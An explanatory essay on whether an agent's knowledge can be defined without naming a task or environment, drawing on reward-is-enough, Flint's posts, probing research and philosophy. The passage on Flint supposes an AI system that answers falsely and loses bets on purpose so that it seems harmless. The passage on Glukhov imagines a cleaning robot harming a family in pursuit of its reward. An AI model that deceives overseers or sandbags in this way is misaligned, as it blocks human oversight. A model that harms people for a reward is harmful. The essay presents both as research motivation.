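# Can an agent's knowledge be defined without naming a task or an environment?

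## What is the dispute about?

Agents such as animals, robots and trained programs store information. A squirrel's brain stores information about where the nuts are, and a chess program's parameters store information about which positions tend to win. Only some of the information in agents seems to count as knowledge. Researchers disagree about which information counts, and about whether anyone can decide this without first specifying the agent's task and environment.

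The dispute took its present form among researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, that the pursuit of reward can account for intelligence and all its parts, including knowledge. A year later Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, replied that the pursuit of reward cannot account for knowledge, because what counts as knowledge depends on the agent's task and environment.

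### An agent and its reward

Silver and his co-authors use a squirrel to explain their idea in a passage of the article, reprinted in McGill University's course slides *Reward is Enough*. They treat the squirrel's brain as the *agent*, which receives observations, such as the smell of a nut, and chooses actions, such as digging or running. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that its actions affect and its observations come from. The squirrel's own legs and stomach are therefore part of the environment, along with the trees and the other squirrels.

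At each step the agent also receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The squirrel's reward could be its hunger with a minus sign in front. Suppose its hunger, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 2, 3, 1 and 1 over four hours. Its rewards are then −2, −3, −1 and −1, which total −7. A squirrel that had lost its nuts and whose hunger stayed at 8 for all four hours would total −32. A *task* is a goal or reward function used to score an agent's behaviour. In this case, the task is to keep hunger low.

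A *policy* is the rule that maps an agent's history or present state to an action. Sutton called it the agent's "intuitive sense of what actions to take" in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts future reward. Sutton described the value function as a sense of how well things are going.

The article's second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally checks the kitchen.

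### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

To keep its hunger low through a winter, a squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. This single goal requires perception, planning, memory and social intelligence. Silver and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of agents in general. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximize the reward an agent gets from its environment.

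Much AI research had instead given each ability its own objective, such as object recognition for perception or parsing for language. An objective written for one ability or job is a *specialised problem formulation*. Silver and colleagues grant that it suits particular applications, but object that it leaves out why an agent has the ability at all. For example, a program can be trained to tell crocodiles from logs, but its objective leaves out why an animal needs to tell them apart, which is that crocodiles may eat it. The McGill University slides also discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier researchers had worked separately on the shapes that stones form, on local tactics and on endgames. AlphaGo's makers trained it to win, and it became better at all of these together.

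The article's claim is narrower than its title suggests. In the AIhub interview, the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked why the article contained so little about internal models of the world. Sutton answered that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to supply the method of solving it. An agent still has to build a model, and the pursuit of reward drives it to do so.

Sutton's older *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising a running total of reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling (2022) distinguishes this claim about what reward can express from reward-is-enough, which concerns what an agent comes to possess by pursuing reward and is the only one of the two that bears directly on knowledge.

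Several critics object to using a single number as the reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that animals and useful machines must balance several rewards that no single number can properly combine, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes the same objection. Vamplew and colleagues agree with Silver about knowledge, however. They allow that several rewards might make learning more efficient, but they do not think an agent strictly needs more than one to acquire knowledge. Glukhov's objection is therefore separate, and it would be just as valid or invalid if the reward were a list of numbers.

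Silver and Sutton, who helped propose the hypothesis, also treat it as a guide to building AI. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported in September that Silver's $5 billion startup aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton told a conference in July that an artificial general intelligence should learn on its own, as a baby does, from actions, observations and reward alone, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. He wants the agent's model to include enough high-level knowledge of the world to answer a question like "if I take this job, will I be happy?"

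### Knowledge as internal information

Silver and colleagues define knowledge as "information that is internal to the agent". According to Wang's *Reward is Enough*, a slide review of their article, they say this information may be stored in the parameters of the agent's functions for selecting actions, predicting cumulative reward, or predicting features of future observations. Parameters are the adjustable numbers, or in an animal the adjustable connections, that determine a function's output.

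Information about one buried nut could affect a squirrel's policy, its predictions of reward and its predictions of observations. The squirrel might turn left at the oak on cold mornings. The reward it predicts might rise as it nears the oak. It might also predict that digging between two particular roots will turn up a nut. The definition covers all three, whether the information is innate or learned.

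The definition does not require the information to be correct or useful. If the squirrel has stored the wrong tree, that is still internal information, and so is the number of mushrooms on a stump it will never visit again. The breadth may well be deliberate, since the article aims to explain where abilities come from, and a loose term is enough for that. This looseness was not new to the field. Two years earlier, Kearney (2019) had pointed out in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* that reinforcement-learning researchers were calling an agent's predictions knowledge without having worked out what conditions a prediction must meet to count as knowledge.

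### Glukhov's objection

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, attacks the hypothesis on many fronts, from economics to the evolution of language. The part about the definition of knowledge takes up only two short paragraphs. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An agent can be full of false or irrelevant internal information and still act reasonably well, for example because constraints from outside guide it. "Information that is internal to the agent" is therefore unsatisfactory as a definition of knowledge.
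2. A defender may try to repair the definition by adding two words, so that knowledge is internal information that is *true* and *relevant*.
3. What is true and what is relevant is often a matter of degree. More importantly, it is often defined with respect to a particular function or ability, and to the environment in which the agent operates.
4. So the agent's knowledge depends on a specialised problem formulation, and a single reward is not enough to account for it.

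The constraints in step 1 come from Glukhov's discussion of the kitchen robot. A robot that cared only for cleanliness might do best to destroy the crockery, the pets and the family, because they make the mess. Its designer has to forbid this beforehand, and the more the robot can do, the more the designer must forbid. If such a robot were forbidden to lift anything made of glass, it would never break a wine glass, even if it had stored the falsehood that wine glasses bounce. It would look careful to someone watching it work, but only because of the designer's rule.

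Step 3 rests on a view that Glukhov illustrates best with a web-building spider, which has poor eyesight and a fine sense of touch and vibration. Sharper eyes could bring it more food, as they do for some other spiders, but they take resources to maintain, and a spider in a web can do without them. How much sight is worth having depends on how and where the spider lives. Glukhov calls weighing this kind of trade-off "the equivalent of" a specialised problem formulation, using the phrase more broadly than Silver and colleagues do. They meant a separate objective that a researcher writes for each ability, whereas Glukhov also counts a trade-off that varies with a creature's circumstances. The squirrel's one reward, in its one wood, might already supply a function and an environment, so it remains open whether step 4 follows from step 3.

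Step 3, as Glukhov states it, describes how truth and relevance are "often" defined, so it allows exceptions, but step 4 omits the "often". To reach step 4, and so the conclusion that no general definition of knowledge exists, he would need the stronger premise that every acceptable account of truth, or every acceptable account of relevance, has to mention a function and an environment. Showing this for either one would be enough, because a definition that requires both truth and relevance depends on whatever each of them depends on. He would also need to show that no other repair works, since step 2 considers only one pair of additions, and a defender who found relevance troublesome could replace it with something else.

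If truth and relevance come in degrees, it is harder to say how much of each is enough for knowledge. Someone who thinks a task must set the cut-off still has to argue for that separately, because something can come in degrees without depending on a task. Height comes in degrees, for example, and a tape measure gives the same figure whatever anyone wants the height for.

### Relevance in the place of justification

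Philosophers have their own definition, which the repaired one partly resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes the traditional analysis, *justified true belief*, under which a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The last condition excludes lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know it would land tails.

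Few philosophers now think the three conditions are sufficient for knowledge. In a case from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, thirsty travellers see a mirage, take it for water, walk to the spot and find real water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true, and they had a fair reason for it, but they still seem not to have known it. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963, and no repair to the definition since then has won wide acceptance. Most philosophers still agree that knowledge requires all three conditions.

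In the dispute over reward, internal information replaces belief and relevance replaces justification, while truth remains a condition. Glukhov mentions in passing that an agent may hold beliefs "unjustified by any rewards", but the repair he considers has no condition about how the agent got its information. This changes which cases count as knowledge. Suppose a random fault in a squirrel's memory stores the location of a nut, and a nut happens to be there. The information is true and will help with hunger, so the repaired definition counts it as knowledge, while the traditional analysis would call it luck. The squirrel's careful count of mushrooms, however, is not knowledge under the repaired definition, because it is fully justified but not relevant.

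Some philosophers hold that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something. In an example of Jason Stanley's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Hannah is willing to say she knows the bank will be open on Saturday when little depends on it. When she has the same evidence but a bill is coming due, she is not. On this view, which is much disputed, knowledge gets harder to have as the matter becomes more important, whereas a relevance condition excludes information that matters to no task.

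### Two kinds of dependence

Glukhov's third step mentions a function and an environment together, but they can vary separately. If the squirrel stays in its own wood and is scored on avoiding hawks instead of keeping hunger low, its information about the buried nuts remains accurate but loses most of its relevance. If it keeps its original task and is moved to another wood, finding nuts matters as much as before, but its stored information about the oak no longer matches its surroundings.

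Formal work on reward already treats the task and the environment as separate choices. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines whether, given a task and an environment, any reward that depends only on the present situation can capture the task, and shows that for some pairs of task and environment none can. It leaves to future work the question closest to this dispute, whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition in an agent as well as the right behaviour.

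A definition of knowledge might therefore depend on a task or an environment without depending on both. The squirrel could be scored on how well it predicts what it will see and smell in its own wood, which requires an environment but no particular task. Its success at finding food could also be averaged over a great many woods, so that the result depends on that task but not on any single wood. To fully answer Glukhov's objection, a definition would have to avoid depending on either a task or an environment.

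## Why is stored information not enough for knowledge?

Nearly everything contains information about something else, and most of that information is nothing like knowledge. A definition that only counted information would not need to name a task, but it would be too broad. Silver and colleagues' phrase, "information that is internal to the agent", comes close to being such a definition.

The usual measure of stored information is *mutual information*, which is how many fewer bits it takes to describe one thing when you know another. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a nut is equally likely to be under any of eight trees, finding it takes three such questions.

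- A squirrel that remembers only which half of the wood the nut is in still needs two questions, so its memory has 3 − 2 = 1 bit of mutual information with the nut's location.
- A squirrel that remembers the exact tree needs no questions, so its memory has 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

This calculation of mutual information does not involve hunger or any other goal, so it does not require a task. It does require an environment, because the probability that the nut is under each tree depends on the particular wood. Mutual information also measures only the correlation between the squirrel's memory and the nut's location, not whether the squirrel uses that memory. It would still be 3 bits if the second squirrel never consulted its memory and starved.

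### Flint's question

In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a sequence of online posts, the independent researcher Alex Flint asks what it means physically for knowledge to accumulate in a region of space. In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to part of it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint wanted a definition that would let him test this claim from the physics alone, without assuming which parts were agents or computers.

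Flint wanted to find out what a machine knows by looking at its internals, because developers who train an AI system by trial and error may not know what it has learned. They could ask it questions or offer it bets, but a system that was trying to seem harmless could answer falsely and lose the bets on purpose. Flint's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. Its owner might want to switch it off even if it had not yet acted on that understanding.

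Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

### Maps, rocks and cameras

He first proposed that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings. This works for sailors charting a coast on paper, since the lines they draw take on the coast's shape. But if they kept the chart on a computer, it would consist of electric charges in memory cells, which look nothing like a coast. The definition also counts as knowledge some things that are not, such as the reflection of trees on a still pond.

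Defining knowledge as mutual information works for the computer, because its charges correlate with the coast however the computer encodes it. Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light bounces off the Earth, strikes the rock and disturbs its electrons in a way that depends on what the light bounced off. The rock gradually acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but it knows nothing about them.

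In *What is Evidence?*, an earlier essay that explains evidence in terms of mutual information, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the opposite claim about rocks. He argues that light from a shoelace hardly changes a rock, so the rock will not be detectably different if the lace comes untied, and that this is why rocks are useless as witnesses in court. The two claims concern different scales, since Yudkowsky means differences that someone could detect and Flint means the state of every electron.

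One of Flint's commenters, duck_master, was willing to say that the rock, described electron by electron, knows about human affairs. Another, TAG, asked how anything could then lack knowledge, and duck_master replied that a thing can still lack knowledge of a particular fact. This is consistent, but it doesn't help with the vacuum cleaner. Flint answered that he would worry less about a machine that had only recorded videos of people than about one that understood people, even if the videos contained all the data needed for that understanding.

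Flint's next definition excludes the rock by counting only information at a digital level of description. A memory cell's electrons can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but engineers group these into two states, 0 and 1. Anyone who knows all the 0s and 1s in a computer can predict the next ones without knowing where any electron is. Flint calls a grouping with this property a *digital abstraction layer* and proposes that knowledge is the mutual information between such a layer and the detailed state of the world.

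This definition fails for a computer that records everything its camera sees. By this definition, the computer would know more than a person, who forgets most of what they see but can build models of the world and act on them. The computer would also gain no knowledge by working out from its recordings how people behave, because processing data cannot increase its mutual information with anything outside it. If the computer then deleted the recordings and kept only its model of how people behave, its knowledge would usually go down.

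### The ship that sinks

All three definitions count too much as knowledge because they ignore whether anything uses the information. Flint's last definition is therefore based on use. Under it, knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become more finely tuned to its particular circumstances.

Flint makes this precise in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) with a test on go-karts. One kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plans its turn. If someone freezes the world just as the kart enters a right-hand bend and replaces the bend with a left-hand one, the kart is already partly committed to turning right, so it takes the new bend worse than if it had approached that bend normally. The swap makes no difference to a simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself. He proposes moving an agent into many similar environments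 in this way, and measuring its knowledge by how much worse it does there than if it had started there.

The test gives a sensible result for cameras. If the simple kart also recorded everything around it, it would have high mutual information with the track, but the swap would still make no difference to its driving. However, the test requires a task and a set of environments, both of which a general definition was supposed to avoid. Someone has to decide what counts as driving well and which environments are similar enough to include.

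Flint rejects this definition for a different reason. Suppose a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coast, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by definition the crew's work produced no knowledge. Flint finds this strange, since anyone who boarded the ship could have watched them draw the map.

A commenter called Pattern did not see the difficulty, since knowledge is lost when people learn something and then die. Flint replied that knowledge can be lost only if it existed in the first place, and under his definition it never did. Saying that the ship might have survived would not help, because the same problem arises for a ship heading into a storm that is certain to destroy it. The definition would also miss the vacuum cleaner that understands people but has not yet acted.

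### Information that could be used

One compromise is to count information that could be used, even if nobody uses it. This includes the map on the ship and excludes the electrons in the rock, at least for any reader we know of. But it leaves open who could use the information, and for what.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the ship, argued that we call the map knowledge because we expect the people around it to be able to read maps. Steiner thought that predicting this from the map's atoms alone would give odd results in unusual cases, so we would have to look at the surroundings to see who might read it. If Steiner is right, whether the map is knowledge depends partly on its environment.

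Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the reader part of the mathematics. They write *V* for the set of prediction methods a reader is able to use, *X* for the stored information and *Y* for whatever the reader is trying to predict. The usable information is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average error the reader can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing it. Both are measured in bits, as with the trees.

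Suppose a note in code names the tree with the nut. Someone with unlimited computing power could break the code, so the note has 3 bits of mutual information with the nut's location. For a reader who cannot break it, the note has about zero bits of usable information until it is decoded, and 3 bits afterward. Xu and colleagues point out that computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. This solves the problem of the computer with the camera. Turning recordings into a model of how people behave adds no observations but makes the information usable to a reader who could not have done that work.

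This definition requires specifying the reader. If V contains every possible prediction method, usable information is the same as mutual information, and the rock again contains a large amount of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise treats the amount as depending on the reader's abilities as well as on what is stored. The formula also requires a choice of Y, but choosing Y specifies less than a task does. For example, the question "Where is the nut?" can be asked without specifying what the reader wants to do with the nut.

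### The alien artefact

Chris Leong, another commenter, doubted that knowledge could be defined without a reader and a purpose. Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only within some frame of interpretation, and that the importance of a fact varies wildly with context and goal. Leong was therefore "somewhat skeptical that goal independent knowledge will have a nice definition".

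Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal. But he asked Leong whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about physics and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

Leong suggested finding the length of the shortest program that could decode an object into useful strings of symbols, and scoring each string by its importance. Leong acknowledged that someone would still have to decide which strings were important. Flint objected that program length alone was not enough, because a random string also needs a long program to produce it. He asked why the laws of physics give their reader power over the world and a random string does not. Measures of structure for observers with limited computing power are a later attempt to distinguish the two.

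Flint did not think simplicity was the answer either. Marks carved in wood to record the moon's path are about as simple as a record can be, but he argued that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics would be far more useful, even as a computer file that was harder to decode.

The difference between the artefact and the rock does not depend on any one goal. The inscription would be useful to a species that wanted to build spaceships and to one that wanted to predict eclipses. But the difference does depend on the reader's abilities. The artefact's makers did most of the decoding in advance, which would matter much less to a reader who could easily work out the same physics from the electrons in a rock. The example is therefore good evidence that a definition of knowledge need not name a particular goal, but weaker evidence that it need not mention readers.

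### Looking inside neural networks

When we ask what an agent knows, the natural choice of reader for its stored information is the rest of the agent. A squirrel's memory of a nut's location is usable if the parts of its brain that choose its actions can access that memory. Researchers can test this directly in artificial neural networks.

Researchers often look for information in a network with a *probe*, a small program that they train to read some property from the network's internal activity. The probe is separate from the network, so its success shows that the information is present but not that the network depends on it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A network receives three numbers, say 2, 3 and 4, and computes 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, and 4 by itself. Its output uses only the 9. A probe could read the 5 perfectly, but changing the 5 would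 have no effect on the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same thing in a network they had trained to count the shapes in an image. They compared what probes could read with the effect of copying internal activity from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the activity at a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but copying that activity did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet copying could change the answer from one to two. A probe can therefore find information that the network does not use and miss information that it does.

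Language models can also contain information that falls short of knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring possible answers. Knowledge is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the method scores the correct answer higher. With two correct wordings and three wrong answers there are six pairs, so if the method gets five right, the model's knowledge of the fact is 5/6. The paper compares scores based on the probabilities a model gives to its words with scores from a probe of its internal activity.

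Across three models and about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Whether the model knew those answers depends on whether the reader has to be part of the model. The definition Gekhman and colleagues use requires a question and a reader, but not a reward.

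Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since come closer to what Flint wanted. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates Claude's internal activity into text. Another Anthropic tool reads a part of that activity called the J-space. Anthropic reports that the word "ERROR" appears there when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts*, the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and feeds many other parts of the network at once. Information there is available to the network as well as to an outside probe, and researchers can establish this without first choosing a task. But a squirrel's count of the mushrooms on a stump could be just as available to the rest of its brain as the location of its nuts, even though only the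 location helps it survive the winter.

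## Does relevance depend on the task?

The repaired definition of knowledge as true and relevant internal information excludes the squirrel's mushroom count only because the count is not relevant. Whether that definition needs a task therefore depends largely on whether we can define relevance without one.

### One bit and two tasks

Decision theorists measure how much a signal helps an agent by its *value of information*. This is the best average score the agent could get with the signal, minus the best it could get without it:

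value of information = E[max_a E(score | a, signal)] − max_a E(score | a)

E is an average over what might happen, and max_a means that the agent takes the action *a* with the best average score. The agent chooses after receiving the signal in the first term and without the signal in the second.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be hot and wet, hot and dry, cold and wet, or cold and dry. An agent stores one bit that always correctly records whether it is hot or cold. In task A, the agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether it is hot or cold. In task B, it gets a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether it is wet or dry.

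- In task A, an agent without the bit has to guess and averages 1/2. With the bit it is always right and averages 1. The bit is worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.
- In task B, the agent averages 1/2 with or without the bit. The bit is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

The weather and the bit are the same in tasks A and B. In both, the bit is true and its mutual information with the weather is 1 bit. A measure of relevance that left out the task would have to give the same figure for A and B, so it could not match the value of information in both.

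A ranking of the agents that ignored the task would also fail. A second agent that stored only whether it was wet would have information worth 0 in task A and 1/2 in task B. The ranking of the two agents therefore reverses when the task changes. Only an agent that stored both bits could do at least as well as each of them at every task.

Relevance also depends on the environment. If hot days were always dry and cold days always wet, the temperature bit would be worth 1/2 in task B, because the agent could work out the answer from it. A weaker correlation might make the bit worth nothing. Suppose half the days are hot, and 80% of hot days and 60% of cold days are dry. The agent's best answer in task B is then "dry" whatever the temperature, so the agent is right 70% of the time with or without the bit. The bit has about 0.03 bits of mutual information with the right answer, but it is worth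 nothing because it never changes the agent's best answer.

### Theories that start from a purpose

When Claude Shannon founded information theory, he deliberately left out relevance because he was studying how to transmit messages, not what they were worth to the people who received them. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed a way to put relevance back. One of their examples is a recording of speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound and keeps everything that matters to someone who wants to know what was said. But it loses the sound of the voice, which someone trying to identify the speaker needs.

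In their method, X is the original signal, X̃ is a compressed version of it, and Y is whatever the compressed version should help to predict. The best compression is the one with the lowest value of

I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y)

where I is mutual information. The first term is the number of bits kept from the original, and the second is the number of bits kept about Y, multiplied by a number β that sets how much those bits are worth.

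In the weather example, what is best to store depends on Y. Let X be the full weather, Y the temperature, and β = 2. Storing nothing gives 0. Storing the full weather gives 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Storing only the temperature gives 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which is the lowest, and so the best, of the three. If Y is instead whether it is wet, storing only the temperature gives 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, which is worse than storing nothing.

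Someone therefore has to choose Y before the method can start. An older method, rate-distortion theory, requires a function that specifies how bad each kind of error is. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) explains that this function determines which features to preserve. Tishby and colleagues objected that people often do not know the right function. Naming a Y, such as the words spoken, is easier, but it is still a choice about what is relevant. However, this Y, like the Y in usable information, specifies less than a task does.

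Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, made goals part of the definition of knowledge. In the early 1980s he proposed a "knowledge level" for describing computer systems, above the level of programs and symbols. At this level, an observer treats the system as an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge, and assumes it will take an action if it knows the action leads to one of its goals. The agent's knowledge is whatever the observer has to attribute to it for this assumption to predict its behaviour.

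Suppose a squirrel digs under an oak. An observer who assumes it wants to eat will conclude that it knows a nut is there, while one who assumes it wants to hide a nut may conclude that it knows the soil is soft. An observer who assumes no goal could conclude neither.

Newell also argued that nobody could list in advance the facts relevant to a goal. A chess player who wants to win needs to consider only facts that could affect a move, but there is no end to these. The queen may be able to take the pawn now, or on the next move, or only if a bishop moves first. He concluded that knowledge is everything the agent could work out in pursuit of its goals, rather than a finite structure inside the agent. This is very different from defining knowledge as "information that is internal to the agent".

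Newell's definition requires some goal, but it does not tie a piece of knowledge to any one goal. The knowledge he attributes to agents is about their environment. A squirrel that knows there is a nut under the oak could use this to eat the nut, move it, or lead a rival away from it, and an observer could infer the same knowledge from any of these actions.

In its section *Knowledge Representation*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines knowledge as the information about a domain that an agent can use to solve problems in that domain. A domain is broader than a task, since it may contain many problems. The agent only has to be able to use the information, so the unused map on Flint's sinking ship counts as knowledge. But someone still has to decide which problems belong to the domain. For example, the squirrel's count is knowledge if the domain includes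 the problem of how many mushrooms are on the stump.

Relevance excludes the mushrooms only after someone has restricted the tasks, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to keep relevance without naming a task. If information were relevant whenever it helped with some possible task, all stored information would be relevant, because for any stored bit there is a possible task that gives a reward of 1 for naming that bit.

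Recent work on general-purpose agents still includes the task. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes agents that have to do many tasks in many environments. A world model is internal information from which an agent can predict how its environment will respond to actions, and Zhu notes that a model need not reproduce every detail, only the properties relevant to its purpose. In the paper's equations, *g* is the task and *e* is the environment. The agent's policy depends on *g*, and so does its reward. The probability of what happens next does not:

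p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, e)

The probability of the next state of the world depends on the present state, the agent's action and the environment, but not on the task. For example, whether a squirrel finds a nut when it digs under the oak does not depend on how anyone scores the squirrel. The task does affect which of these probabilities are worth learning.

### The cost of accuracy

Storing information also takes energy and space. If storing the temperature bit took 0.6 points off the agent's score, the bit would not be worth keeping even in task A.

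Glukhov gives a simple model of such costs, based on how the senses send signals to the brain. Light-sensitive cells in the eye overlap in the colours they respond to, so the brain receives much the same signal through several channels and can correct errors. If one transmission goes wrong with probability f, then sending the signal N times reduces the chance of an error to roughly f^N. The payoff is

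−αf^N − βN

where α is the cost of an error and β is the cost of each transmission. (This β is unrelated to the one in the information bottleneck.) With f = 0.1 and β = 1, the payoffs are:

| Times sent (N) | Payoff when α = 1,000 | Payoff when α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −2 |
| 2 | −12 | −2.1 |
| 3 | −4 | −3.01 |
| 4 | −4.1 | −4.001 |

The best N is 3 when the penalty for an error is 1,000, as it might be when a squirrel mistakes a hawk for a pigeon, and 1 when the penalty is 10, as it might be when the squirrel mistakes a bad nut for a good one. In either case, a signal sent three times is wrong about once in a thousand. The stakes affect only whether that accuracy is worth sending it three times.

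The web-building spider's poor eyesight fits this model, since visual mistakes do the spider little harm. Glukhov gives other examples of senses that differ with a creature's way of life. Nocturnal birds have more cells that work in dim light than cells that detect colour, and birds, unlike humans, can see ultraviolet light.

Glukhov takes the model to show that a single reward is not enough, because there is no unique, objective way to measure the harm from an error and the resources used by a transmission in the same units. But a squirrel's reward could supply the units. If the squirrel is scored on hunger, an error makes it miss a meal and extra nerve cells use up some of its food, so both can be measured as hunger. Glukhov accepts that evolution might produce the combination of error and transmission that most benefits a species in its circumstances. The model supports his claim that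 the right amount of accuracy varies with an agent's circumstances, but one reward in one environment might be enough to determine that amount.

### Significance and interests

Philosophers of science similarly dispute which truths are worth finding. Nobody thinks scientists should collect truths indiscriminately, since they could then spend their time measuring the distances between grains of sand. In *The Third Way*, Kitcher (2002) gave up his earlier view that a truth's significance is objective and comes from identifying natural kinds and unifying principles. He argued instead that significance depends on people and their changing interests.

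Kitcher compares science to making maps. A good map has to match the place, which is an objective standard, but people choose what the map includes and how accurate it has to be. A hiker and a plumber need different maps of the same village, and both maps can be correct.

*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) shows that it is hard to explain significance without referring to anyone's interests. A truth isn't significant just because it leads to other truths, since it might only help someone catalogue trivia. The other truths would have to be significant already, which makes the definition circular. Nor can we measure a truth's significance by how many others it leads to, because most inquiries could lead to infinitely many.

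Magnus also describes how a question can lose its significance. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, because this might have been a clue to the cause. Once they had found the bacterium, the question no longer mattered. They still wanted to treat syphilis, and the records were as true as before, but they now knew the cause. The value of information also depends on what else an agent knows. If the agent in task A acquires a reliable thermometer, the value of its stored temperature bit falls from 1/2 to 0. To judge relevance, then, we may need to know the agent's other information as well as its task and environment.

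The interests Kitcher has in mind are not all practical. Magnus gives the example of a child who sees a fossil *Tyrannosaurus* and wants to know what dinosaurs were like. The child's curiosity makes the question significant even if the answer has no use. This kind of significance depends on somebody's curiosity, but not on a task in the ordinary sense.

Others think that some truths are worth knowing regardless of what anyone cares about. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher recalls how American physicists asked for public money to build a huge particle accelerator, the superconducting supercollider. They argued that it would continue a line of inquiry that had led from atoms to electrons to quarks. The politicians refused, judging other demands more urgent. The two sides disagreed about what the discovery would be worth, and more physics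 would not have settled that.

### Do trivial truths contain less truth?

In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2012), the philosopher Nick Treanor suggests a different reason some truths seem trivial: they may contain less truth. Sentences don't all contain the same amount of truth. For example, "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more than "Affan has a daughter". Likewise, the sentence "stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity" may contain more truth than a sentence giving the distance between two grains of sand. This would explain why anyone trying to understand the world would rather learn about the stars, without the inference many philosophers draw that inquiry must aim at something besides truth, such as importance.

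Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, uses gold to make the same point. Miners prefer nuggets to dust, but nuggets contain more gold, so this preference does not show that miners want something besides gold.

He also imagines two people with extraordinary memories. Smith travels the world and learns everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Jones has spent his whole life in a windowless room, taking measurements with a tape measure and remembering each one. Jones learns as many truths as Smith, but Smith still seems to know far more, and we can judge this without asking what either wants to do.

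If Treanor is right, someone defending Silver and colleagues' definition could appeal to the amount of knowledge instead of its relevance. The squirrel's mushroom count would then be knowledge, but only a tiny amount of it, and nobody would have to name a task.

In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor rejects measuring truth by the practical abilities a person gains from learning it. He argues that people can do more because they know more, so knowledge explains ability rather than consisting in it. He adds that abilities are as hard to count as truths.

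His first point is a good reason not to confuse the value of information with knowledge. When the agent moves from task A to task B, the value of its temperature bit falls from 1/2 to 0. A definition that requires knowledge to be relevant to the current task implies that the agent has stopped knowing whether it is hot, which would be a strange thing to say.

But Treanor does not have a working measure of amount to put in the place of relevance. He considers three:

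- Counting truths fails because there are infinitely many. At the age of ten he was ignorant of infinitely many truths, and he still is, but he is less ignorant than he was.
- The next idea is to take the possible world least like ours that a person's knowledge leaves open, and measure how different it is from ours. Learning that electrons exist rules out much stranger worlds than learning that a shirt has an even number of threads. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this measure nobody would know more after learning a theorem.
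- He settles on similarity. A person knows more when the world is more like their knowledge represents it as being.

Treanor acknowledges that similarity is poorly understood. He also says that to show that the amount of knowledge doesn't depend on anyone's interests, someone would have to refute some famous arguments against the idea that things can be objectively more or less similar overall.

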